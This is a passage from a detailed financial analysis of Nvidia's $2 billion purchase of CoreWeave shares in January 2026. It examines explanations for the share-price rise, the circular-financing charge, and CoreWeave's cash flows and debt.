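Here α is the number of new shares divided by the total number of shares after the sale. The result is the gain in the company's value, excluding the new cash, as a percentage of its value before the sale. For CoreWeave, α is 4.4%, the discount is 6.2% and the abnormal return is 5.2%, so the total gain is about 5.8%, or $2.7 billion. The adjustment is small because Nvidia bought a small part of the company. It is much larger in Hertzel and Smith's sample, where the average discount was about 20%.

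In *Relationships, Corporate Governance, and Performance* (2009), Karen Wruck and YiLin Wu found that share prices rose more after private placements when the buyer formed a new relationship with the company, especially one that gave the buyer a role in governance. That predicts a modest reaction to Nvidia's purchase, since Nvidia had worked with CoreWeave for years and got no known role in its governance.

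*Corporate Equity Ownership, Strategic Alliances, and Product Market Relationships* (2000), by Jeffrey Allen and Gordon Phillips, is closer to this case because it examines companies' purchases of large blocks of shares in other companies. It found that the share price rose more when the two companies also had an alliance, joint venture or other business link. Allen and Phillips suggest that such a stake can make an alliance work better and ease a shortage of finance. Both could apply to CoreWeave, though its existing ties to Nvidia again make it unclear how much the January purchase added.

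Linck, Hertzel and colleagues found that the early gains tend not to last. CoreWeave's shares fell later that week, which fits the pattern, but the researchers measured performance over years, and a fall within four days could have many other causes.

### What each explanation predicts

The rise in CoreWeave's shares has at least six possible causes, and several may have acted together. These causes should have different effects on CoreWeave's bonds, its rivals' shares and its own share price over the following days.

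| Explanation | CoreWeave's bonds | Rivals' shares | Following days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less fear that CoreWeave will run short of money | Clear rise | Rise, if Nvidia might support them too | Gain lasts |
| Purchase by a buyer that knows the business | Rise | Little change | Gain lasts |
| Help with land and power | Small rise | Fall, if they compete for the same sites | Gain lasts |
| Early access to new chips | Little change | Fall | Gain lasts |
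| Analysts' rating changes | Little change | Little change | Gain may fade |
| Covering by short sellers | No change | No change | Gain reverses |

The last column is the least useful in practice, because CoreWeave's ordinary swings over a few days are larger than the gain itself.

### Less fear of a shortage of money

Before the deal, investors worried about how CoreWeave would pay for its data centers. According to IFR, falling bond prices raised the company's cost of borrowing, which made its plans look less affordable and pushed the bonds down further. Some of its bonds had dropped below 90 cents on the dollar, and the cost of five-year borrowing had passed 12%.

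Alex Platt, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told IFR that the deal was mainly about "derisking the concerns over CoreWeave's financing and capital structure". Platt did not think Nvidia's money would pay for the construction. He estimated that the additional 5 gigawatts could require as much as $80 billion in financing. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia buys $2B worth of CoreWeave's stock to accelerate AI factory buildout* (2026) cites a Barron's estimate of more than $250 billion in total costs. Nvidia's $2 billion is 2.5% of the first figure and less than 1% of the second. But lenders are repaid before shareholders, so new share capital protects them against some losses and may lead them to charge less interest.

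Lowering the interest rate on $80 billion of debt by one percentage point would save CoreWeave $800 million a year. Over four years, the savings would exceed the $2.9 billion that investors added to the company's value on Monday. They would build up gradually, because CoreWeave would not borrow all the money at once.

A lower risk of collapse could also explain the rise, even if CoreWeave saved nothing on interest. Suppose investors think CoreWeave has a 20% chance of a financial collapse that would leave its shares worthless. If Nvidia's support lowers that chance to 15%, the chance of survival rises from 80% to 85%, and the shares should rise by about 6%.

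IFR reports that CoreWeave's bonds rallied after the announcement, as this explanation predicts. BondbloX's *Nvidia Invests Additional $2bn in CoreWeave* gives a price of 98.1 cents on the dollar for the 9.25% bonds due in 2030, a yield of 9.8%. The Next Web dates the peak in CoreWeave's credit spread, the extra interest that investors demand for the risk of default, to December 2025. The bonds' recovery from below 90 cents had therefore begun before the deal, and Nvidia should not be credited with all of it. A reader can separate the deal's effect from the earlier recovery by comparing the bond's trades on 23 and 26 January in TRACE, the public record of US corporate bond trades.

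*Here are the winners and losers (so far) in bitcoin mining* (2026) reports that shares of Core Scientific, which leases data center space to CoreWeave, were up just under 2% on Monday morning while most similar companies fell. This offers some further support for the financial explanation, because a landlord benefits when its tenant is more likely to pay the rent. But a landlord might also benefit if the tenant needs more space, so finance isn't the only possible explanation for the rise.

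Worries about CoreWeave's funding may also explain why the shares fell back during the day. Huang told CNBC that the funding needed for 5 gigawatts was "really quite significant" and that Nvidia was providing a small percentage of it. Barchart's *CoreWeave Stock Is Challenging Its 200-Day Moving Average on Nvidia Investment* (2026) argues that Huang's remarks made the shares less attractive. Investors who first saw the purchase as a rescue may then have realized how much more CoreWeave would have to borrow or raise by selling shares. This is only a guess without the time of the interview, which would show whether the shares fell after it.

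IFR also writes that Nvidia "offered to backstop" CoreWeave's plans, but in their announcement the companies only mentioned using Nvidia's financial strength and gave no guarantee. Some of Monday's buyers may also have assumed that Nvidia had offered a backstop.

### A purchase by a company that knows CoreWeave

As CoreWeave's supplier and customer, Nvidia knows more about the business than most investors. Barchart's *Nvidia Just Gave You a $2 Billion Reason to Buy CoreWeave Stock* (2026) attributes the rise to investors who saw the deal as a strong endorsement of CoreWeave's strategy. Platt likewise called the purchase a "vote of confidence".

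The purchase is a weaker endorsement than it looks, partly because Nvidia has chip sales to protect. Nvidia was worth more than $4.6 trillion, so $2 billion was about 0.04% of its value. A Silicon Valley banker told IFR that the sum was "a mere drop in the ocean" for Nvidia and a small price for keeping customers on its chips. Nvidia also paid less than the market price, so the purchase isn't evidence that it thought the shares were worth $98.

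Bond prices can't be used to distinguish this explanation from easing fears that CoreWeave would run short of money, because good news about its business would also make its debt safer. The two explanations also overlap, since lenders may have been reassured both by the $2 billion and by Nvidia in particular choosing to provide it.

### Sites, power and early access to chips

Investors had good reason to care about Nvidia's help with land and power. In November 2025 CoreWeave cut its forecasts for revenue and investment because it could not get data center capacity quickly enough, and its shares fell 16.3% the next day, from $105.52 to $88.30, according to Fintool. If a shortage of sites could cause a fall that large, a credible promise of help could plausibly add 5% to the share price, although the companies named no site and no sum of money.

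Shares in many companies that compete with CoreWeave fell on Monday, as would be expected if investors thought CoreWeave would win sites and chips at its rivals' expense. Cipher Mining, CleanSpark, IREN and TeraWulf, bitcoin miners that are turning to AI computing, were down between 5% and 9%, according to *Here are the winners and losers (so far) in bitcoin mining*. In that article, James Van Straten, an analyst at the news site CoinDesk, said that Nvidia might now give CoreWeave priority for its chips and that the smaller companies could find it harder to raise money.

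The miners are a poor test because the falling price of bitcoin was pushing their shares down. CleanSpark's shares also suffered from worries about power cuts in Tennessee and from a filing that showed a pay package of roughly $45 million for its chief executive, according to Matthew Sigel of the investment firm VanEck.

Nebius is a closer rival, since it also rents out Nvidia chips. ts2.tech's *Nebius stock price jumps nearly 8%* (2026) reports that Nebius's shares were up 7.6% on Tuesday afternoon. CoreWeave's rose 10.73% that day. Nebius's rise fits better with investors expecting Nvidia to support similar companies, as it did in March when it invested about $2 billion in Nebius. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that CoreWeave had gained chips at Nebius's expense. It also suggests that much of CoreWeave's rise on Tuesday was part of a wider move in AI computing shares. A comparison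 for Monday would need Nebius's closing price on 23 January.

Intel's shares fell 5.72% on the day CoreWeave announced plans to use Nvidia's Vera processor, which competes with Intel's products. *Stock Market Update* describes the fall as a continuation of the slide that followed Intel's quarterly results, published shortly before, so CoreWeave's announcement may not have caused it. Nvidia's shares fell 0.70%, slightly more than the semiconductor index. That is weak evidence about whether investors expected more chip sales, because 0.70% of Nvidia's value was more than $30 billion, many times what it had invested in CoreWeave.

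Early access to chips is probably the weakest explanation that depends on the deal itself. CoreWeave already had a record of installing new Nvidia systems first, so investors learned little new, and better access to chips would not obviously make CoreWeave's bonds rally.

### Analysts and short sellers

D.A. Davidson upgraded CoreWeave on 26 January, with a price target of $110, according to Barchart. Platt, who works at the bank, was telling reporters that the Nvidia deal reduced financing risk, so the upgrade was probably a response to the deal. It could still have brought in some buyers who would not have acted on the announcement alone.

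Deutsche Bank's upgrade is a bigger problem for measuring the deal's effect over two days. The Motley Fool cites both the upgrade and Nvidia's investment as reasons for Tuesday's rise, and their contributions cannot be separated using the share price. Analysts and executives can also move the shares without a deal. On 12 January, the shares rose 12.22%, more than twice as much as on the day of Nvidia's announcement, and *Stock Market Today, Jan. 12* (2026) cites new analyst coverage and comments by CoreWeave's chief executive.

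Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back later at a lower price. When the price jumps, some buy shares quickly to limit their losses. This buying, called covering, pushes the price up further. Many CoreWeave shares had been sold short. Equibles lists 49.2 million on 15 January and 46.7 million on 30 January, equal to about 11% of the Class A shares.

The fall of 2.5 million in shares sold short between those dates is too small to explain much of the price rise. Investors traded 93.9 million shares over the Monday and Tuesday, so even if all the net covering happened on those two days, it made up less than 3% of trading. The number of shares sold short had fallen faster in the first half of January, by 3.7 million. By 13 February it had risen to 50.7 million, above its level before the deal.

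These counts are taken only twice a month, so they could miss a burst of covering. Some short sellers may have bought shares on Monday morning, and others may have sold short at the higher price later in the week. That would fit the early peak and later fall, but it would not explain why the bonds rose.

The number of CoreWeave shares sold short fell by 12% in January 2026, although short sellers were not retreating from technology shares in general. S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Short interest in IT stocks reaches 13-month high in January* (2026) reports that average short interest in North American technology companies rose from 6.29% of shares at the end of December to 6.44% at the end of January. More than half of the fall in CoreWeave shares sold short came before 15 January, when nobody outside Nvidia and CoreWeave is known to have heard of the deal.

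## Testing whether Nvidia's money comes back to Nvidia

Nvidia probably got part of its $2 billion back in chip orders, because CoreWeave spends heavily on Nvidia hardware and has disclosed no limits on how it can use the money. It is much harder to show that the purchase led to chip sales Nvidia would not have made anyway. Critics of circular financing, in which a supplier funds a customer that then buys the supplier's products, often treat these two claims as one.

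### The charge

Bloomberg described the January purchase as the latest of the "circular financing deals" that had raised the valuations of AI companies and fed fears of a bubble. Jander, of the research firm Futuriom, also calls it circular. In its simplest form, the accusation is that Nvidia pays CoreWeave $2 billion, CoreWeave spends it on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia reports the money as sales.

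A more serious version of the charge concerns borrowing. CoreWeave buys much of its equipment with loans, but lenders don't cover the full price, so it has to find the rest. CoreWeave says that under a $7.6 billion loan facility from 2024, it can borrow only a percentage of the depreciated cost of GPU servers and related equipment, depending on the credit rating of the customer who will use them. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*, a newsletter post on Nvidia's support for cloud companies, that Nvidia's share purchases help fill this gap. CoreWeave does not disclose the percentage, but if lenders covered 80%, $2 billion would be enough to buy $10 billion of equipment, or $20 billion if they covered 90%.

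The accounting makes such deals attractive to Nvidia. A chip sale adds to revenue and profit right away, while the shares Nvidia buys are recorded as an asset, not an expense. If the customer fails, Nvidia reports a loss on its investments, but its past sales figures stay the same. At a gross margin of 70%, roughly what Nvidia has earned in recent years, about $2.9 billion of extra chip sales would make up for losing the full $2 billion. That is less than a tenth of what CoreWeave plans to spend in 2026, so Nvidia could profit overall even if the shares became worthless.

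Other critics are more worried about the whole market than about CoreWeave. In *This is the problem with the circular AI economy*, Financial Times columnist Rana Foroohar (2026) discusses what would happen if the "Jenga tower" of Nvidia's vendor financing collapsed. Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia equity investments hit $99bn in two years* that Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, calls Nvidia's investments overreaching.

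The US Federal Reserve says in its November 2026 report on financial stability that chipmakers often guarantee the resale value of GPUs that smaller companies pledge as collateral, and often buy shares in the same companies. The Fed calls this circular financing and warns that a downturn could hurt the chipmakers far more than the liabilities on their balance sheets suggest. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) summarizes the report in Chinese.

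Maureen Tkacik of the American Prospect makes a different accusation, that Nvidia has repeatedly propped up CoreWeave's share price. *The Nvidia B-Plot, Featuring Magnetar Capital and CoreWeave* (Heer, 2026) quotes the main passage. Tkacik notes that the shares rose when Nvidia disclosed its holding in May 2025, when it placed the capacity order that September, and when it bought shares in January 2026.

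Tkacik's account is partly supported, since Nvidia bought a sixth of CoreWeave's public offering, which Tkacik calls a "dud". But parts of it are misleading. Tkacik writes that Nvidia had "amassed" nearly $1 billion of shares by May 2025, but that was their market value. Nvidia had paid $350 million for them and owned about three-quarters of them before the offering. Tkacik also calls the January price "eye-popping", although it was 6% below the market price, and the gain that followed had disappeared by the end of that week.

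### What CoreWeave and Nvidia reply

CoreWeave told Reuters that it would spend the $2 billion on research, staff and data centers, not Nvidia hardware. According to Jander, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, instead told Bloomberg that the charge that Nvidia's money would come back to it was "ridiculous" because Nvidia had supplied only a small portion of the money CoreWeave would need.

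CoreWeave therefore denies that the money goes back to Nvidia, while Huang argues that the sum is too small to matter. Both could be right, but neither answers the argument about borrowing. CoreWeave can use a small amount of share capital to support borrowing for a much larger purchase, without paying Nvidia any of the original $2 billion.

Dina reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and now also its interim chief executive, has called the company's investments a "flywheel", a heavy wheel that keeps a machine turning. With that comparison, Kress does not deny that the investments help Nvidia sell chips.

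### Payments in each direction

| Payment | From | To | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share purchases before 2026 | Nvidia | CoreWeave | About $350 million |
| Share purchase, January 2026 | Nvidia | CoreWeave | $2 billion |
| Cloud services, 2025 | Nvidia | CoreWeave | $326.3 million |
| Cloud services, first quarter of 2026 | Nvidia | CoreWeave | $59.6 million |
| Direct purchases, 2025 | CoreWeave | Nvidia | 17% of CoreWeave's supplier purchases |
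| Chips inside other companies' servers | CoreWeave | Nvidia, through server makers | Not disclosed |

CoreWeave does not give a dollar figure for the 17%. If its purchases from suppliers came to about the $10.3 billion it spent on investment in 2025, Nvidia's share was about $1.75 billion, more than five times what Nvidia paid for cloud services. CoreWeave's total purchases may have been higher, because it also bought equipment on credit and may count operating costs such as power as purchases.

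The 17% probably leaves out much of what CoreWeave spends on Nvidia chips, because CoreWeave also gets them inside servers from other manufacturers. CoreWeave's first-quarter accounts give an idea of how much it relies on these companies. They list $4.6 billion of unpaid liabilities for property and equipment, including equipment that manufacturers had financed. CoreWeave also turned $1.5 billion of earlier bills into debt under financing arrangements with manufacturers. Neither figure shows how much was for Nvidia chips.

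If Nvidia ultimately received half of CoreWeave's 2025 investment spending, directly or through server makers, it got more than $5 billion. Half is an assumption, but any plausible share would far exceed what Nvidia paid CoreWeave for cloud services. Most of the money CoreWeave spends on Nvidia chips must therefore come from other customers and lenders. This supports Huang's reply, at least for the years before the January purchase.

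### When Nvidia has to pay for unsold capacity

Nvidia's capacity order is more directly circular than its share purchase. Nvidia sells CoreWeave chips and also promises to rent computing power that CoreWeave cannot sell to anybody else. This lowers CoreWeave's risk in buying more chips than its customers' orders require.

The companies signed the order in September 2025 under their April 2023 services agreement. CoreWeave offers its capacity to other customers first, and until 13 April 2032 Nvidia must buy whatever remains unsold. Verdict reports that the obligation applies only if CoreWeave meets standards for delivery and availability of the service. CoreWeave therefore could not charge Nvidia for a data center that was unfinished or broke down too often.

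The order works like insurance, in that Nvidia owes little or nothing when demand is strong and CoreWeave sells its capacity elsewhere. Nvidia's largest payments would come in a slump, when its own chip sales would probably be falling too. CoreWeave's long take-or-pay contracts with other customers give Nvidia some protection, but the risk grows when those contracts end or if a large customer cannot pay.

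CoreWeave gives the order's initial value as $6.3 billion, but that revenue is not guaranteed. Spread evenly over the order's six and a half years, it would come to about $240 million a quarter. In the first quarter of 2026, Nvidia paid CoreWeave $59.6 million for all services, less than its quarterly average of about $82 million in 2025. Payments can lag behind use, but these figures suggest that Nvidia had bought little or no unsold capacity by then.

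Nvidia says it placed the order to guarantee that computing capacity will be there when needed, according to Bloomberg Law's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025). This is plausible, since Nvidia does use rented computing power. But a company that only wanted capacity would normally reserve a fixed amount, not agree to take whatever other customers leave.

### How far $2 billion goes at CoreWeave

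CoreWeave spent $7.7 billion in cash on property and equipment in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, the net proceeds of the sale to Nvidia would have lasted about 23 days. CoreWeave plans capital expenditure of $37 billion to $39 billion for all of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). Nvidia's $2 billion is about 5% of that amount.

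These comparisons favor Huang. But the money looks much more important in CoreWeave's cash flows for the first quarter, when it arrived.

| First quarter of 2026 | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| **Sources of cash** | |
| Operations | 2,984 |
| New debt | 3,290 |
| Sale of shares to Nvidia, after costs | 1,985 |
| Reduction in cash balances | 810 |
| **Uses of cash** | |
| Property and equipment | 7,695 |
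| Debt repayments | 1,335 |
| Other | 39 |

Nvidia supplied 22% of the cash CoreWeave used that quarter and 38% of the new money it raised from lenders and investors. CoreWeave ended March with $2,244 million of unrestricted cash. Without the sale to Nvidia, and with everything else unchanged, it would have had about $260 million, enough for three days' spending on property and equipment.

Nvidia's purchase also strengthened CoreWeave's balance sheet. At the end of March CoreWeave had $24.9 billion of debt and $4.8 billion of stockholders' equity, which is its assets minus everything it owes. Its debt was 5.2 times its equity, and would have been nine times without Nvidia's money. Lenders also look at a company's market value, which was far higher than $4.8 billion, so these ratios exaggerate how much Nvidia improved CoreWeave's ability to borrow.

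If Nvidia had refused to invest, CoreWeave could have borrowed more, sold shares to another investor or ordered equipment later. In April it issued $6.8 billion of notes and sold Jane Street $1 billion of shares at a higher price than Nvidia had paid. CoreWeave's *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand* also lists a $3.1 billion term loan and more than $10 billion raised through unsecured debt and convertible bonds. This much access to money makes it hard to argue that CoreWeave depended on Nvidia's $2 billion, although Nvidia's support in January may have made the later investors more willing.

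Customers' advance payments are another large source of money. At the end of March CoreWeave had $7.5 billion of deferred revenue, which is mostly money for services it has yet to provide. That is nearly four times what Nvidia paid for its January shares.

CoreWeave's financial position has since worsened. Tkacik puts its debt at $35 billion by early May. Its net interest expense reached $846 million in the third quarter, so $2 billion would now cover only about seven months of interest. Parekh reports that the yields on its bonds passed 15% in October. Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, cites an analyst who calls CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business". If Nvidia invested another $2 billion under these conditions, it would be easier to argue that CoreWeave's chip purchases depended on the money.

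### What the promise about spending is worth

CoreWeave could easily keep its promise not to spend the $2 billion on Nvidia hardware. Its operating expenses in the first quarter, excluding depreciation and share-based pay, were about $900 million. At that rate, they would use up the $2 billion in less than seven months, and CoreWeave also has data centers to build and equip.

But money is interchangeable. Suppose CoreWeave planned to spend $2 billion on buildings and staff and $6 billion on servers, and had $8 billion from other sources. Nvidia then adds $2 billion, and CoreWeave uses it for the buildings and staff. CoreWeave has kept its promise, but it now has $2 billion left over from its other sources. What it does with that money determines whether Nvidia benefits:

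- If CoreWeave buys more servers, Nvidia sells more chips.
- If CoreWeave borrows $2 billion less, Nvidia's sales stay the same, and CoreWeave has less debt.
- If CoreWeave builds another data center, it will eventually need chips to fill it, and its customers' contracts currently specify Nvidia's.

The promise would mean more if CoreWeave could not have paid for the buildings without Nvidia's money. That money would then have gone into construction without freeing other cash for chips. Even then, CoreWeave would have built a place to put Nvidia GPUs.

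CoreWeave's lenders already finance GPU servers, which they can take as collateral. They are less willing to pay for research and salaries, so it makes sense to use share capital for those, and the promise may accurately describe CoreWeave's budget. But Nvidia's money could still come back to Nvidia indirectly, because using share capital for salaries leaves more of CoreWeave's other cash for the part of the server price that lenders won't cover.

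Outsiders also have no way to check the promise. CoreWeave reports its cash as a whole and does not track what it did with Nvidia's money. Its restricted cash, which it can use only for particular purposes, rose by $73 million in the first quarter, so it was not holding the $2 billion in a restricted account at the end of March.

### What would show that Nvidia gained sales

To prove that the share purchase created sales, a critic would have to show that CoreWeave bought more Nvidia chips because of it and that Nvidia could not have sold those chips to another customer.

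A contract term requiring CoreWeave to spend a certain amount on Nvidia products would be the clearest evidence for the first point. The purchase agreement and the full collaboration framework are not public, so nobody outside the companies can rule out such a term.

CoreWeave's purchase orders would also support the charge if they showed that it planned its 2026 chip orders before the negotiations with Nvidia and increased them soon after the sale. An increase in total capital expenditure would be weaker evidence, because new customer contracts could also explain it. CoreWeave's backlog of contracted revenue had reached about $132.5 billion by the third quarter of 2026, so it had good reason to buy more chips regardless of Nvidia's investment.

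Records of how CoreWeave tried to raise money in January would show whether it had alternatives. The charge that Nvidia's money comes back to Nvidia would be much stronger if lenders had refused to finance a particular GPU order until CoreWeave raised more equity, then agreed once Nvidia had paid. CoreWeave's low cash balance and the high yields on its bonds make this possible. Its successful fundraising in April makes it less likely, at least for any order that could have waited three months.

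The second point is harder to prove while chips are scarce. If Nvidia can sell every GPU it makes, an extra order from CoreWeave means fewer GPUs for another customer, and Nvidia's total sales don't change. According to CoreWeave's chief executive, prices for access to recent Nvidia chips were still reaching new highs in August 2026. The purchase could still have benefited Nvidia by steering chips to a customer that doesn't design its own. A growing inventory of unsold GPUs at Nvidia, or idle GPUs at CoreWeave, would suggest that the investment was replacing real demand.

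The price Nvidia paid for the CoreWeave shares is another test, because a seller can disguise a discount on its products by overpaying for something the customer sells. US accounting rules generally require the seller to subtract the overpayment from its revenue. Nvidia paid less than the market price, so the purchase contained no hidden discount of this kind.

On the available evidence, the purchase probably let CoreWeave order some equipment sooner or on better terms. Because chips were in short supply, the purchase may have affected which companies got chips more than how many Nvidia sold.

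### Nvidia's other investments in 2026

The CoreWeave purchase is a small part of what Nvidia invested in 2026. By early September, Nvidia had committed more than $40 billion to financing deals that year, according to Dina, including $30 billion for OpenAI in February. It also put $2 billion into Nebius and committed at least $6.5 billion to companies that make optical technology. On 26 July it held $99 billion of shares and similar investments, up from about $7 billion a year earlier.

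The $99 billion doesn't measure how much Nvidia has paid its customers. It includes large gains, such as those on Intel shares that cost Nvidia $5 billion and were worth $30 billion at the end of June. CoreWeave and OpenAI need Nvidia chips for their main business, but Intel is chiefly a chipmaker itself, and the optical companies are more likely to be suppliers than customers.

Nvidia's investment in OpenAI may matter more for CoreWeave's chip purchases than its stake in CoreWeave does. OpenAI is a large CoreWeave customer, so Nvidia's money can go to OpenAI, then to CoreWeave as rent for computing power, and then back to Nvidia for chips. Counting only payments between Nvidia and CoreWeave would miss this route. Nobody can tell which dollars paid CoreWeave, though, because OpenAI also has its own revenue and other investors, and Nvidia's $30 billion was about 27% of the funding round it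 joined.

Nvidia's guarantees and other commitments to support new data centers are much larger than its direct investments in AI cloud companies. The Information, a technology news site, counted as much as $164.5 billion of these commitments as of Nvidia's July quarter, according to Parekh. They include promises to buy capacity and to pay landlords if tenants default. That maximum is more than 20 times the little over $7 billion that Nvidia had invested or agreed to invest directly in AI cloud companies. Nvidia would owe the full amount only if nearly everything went wrong.

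Guarantees of this kind are common among large technology companies. The Fed counted more than $2 trillion of guarantees and take-or-pay contracts at Nvidia and six others, plus more than $1 trillion of leases that had yet to start, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). These figures are total future payments, so they are not directly comparable with debt. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned that such arrangements can make market declines worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides". CoreWeave's share sale to Nvidia is unusually easy to follow because the price, the number of shares and the date are all public.

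*Nvidia Is the Central Bank to AI's Circular Economy* (Uberti, Mollica and Galkina, 2026) counts at least 293 Nvidia deals since 2023 and says they often boosted demand for its chips. The article draws on filings for 30 September and puts Nvidia's stake in CoreWeave at 10%, which suggests that Nvidia had not sold many of its CoreWeave shares by then. Kress told analysts in November that Nvidia still had "a lot of work" to do to decide whether these were the right types of investments.
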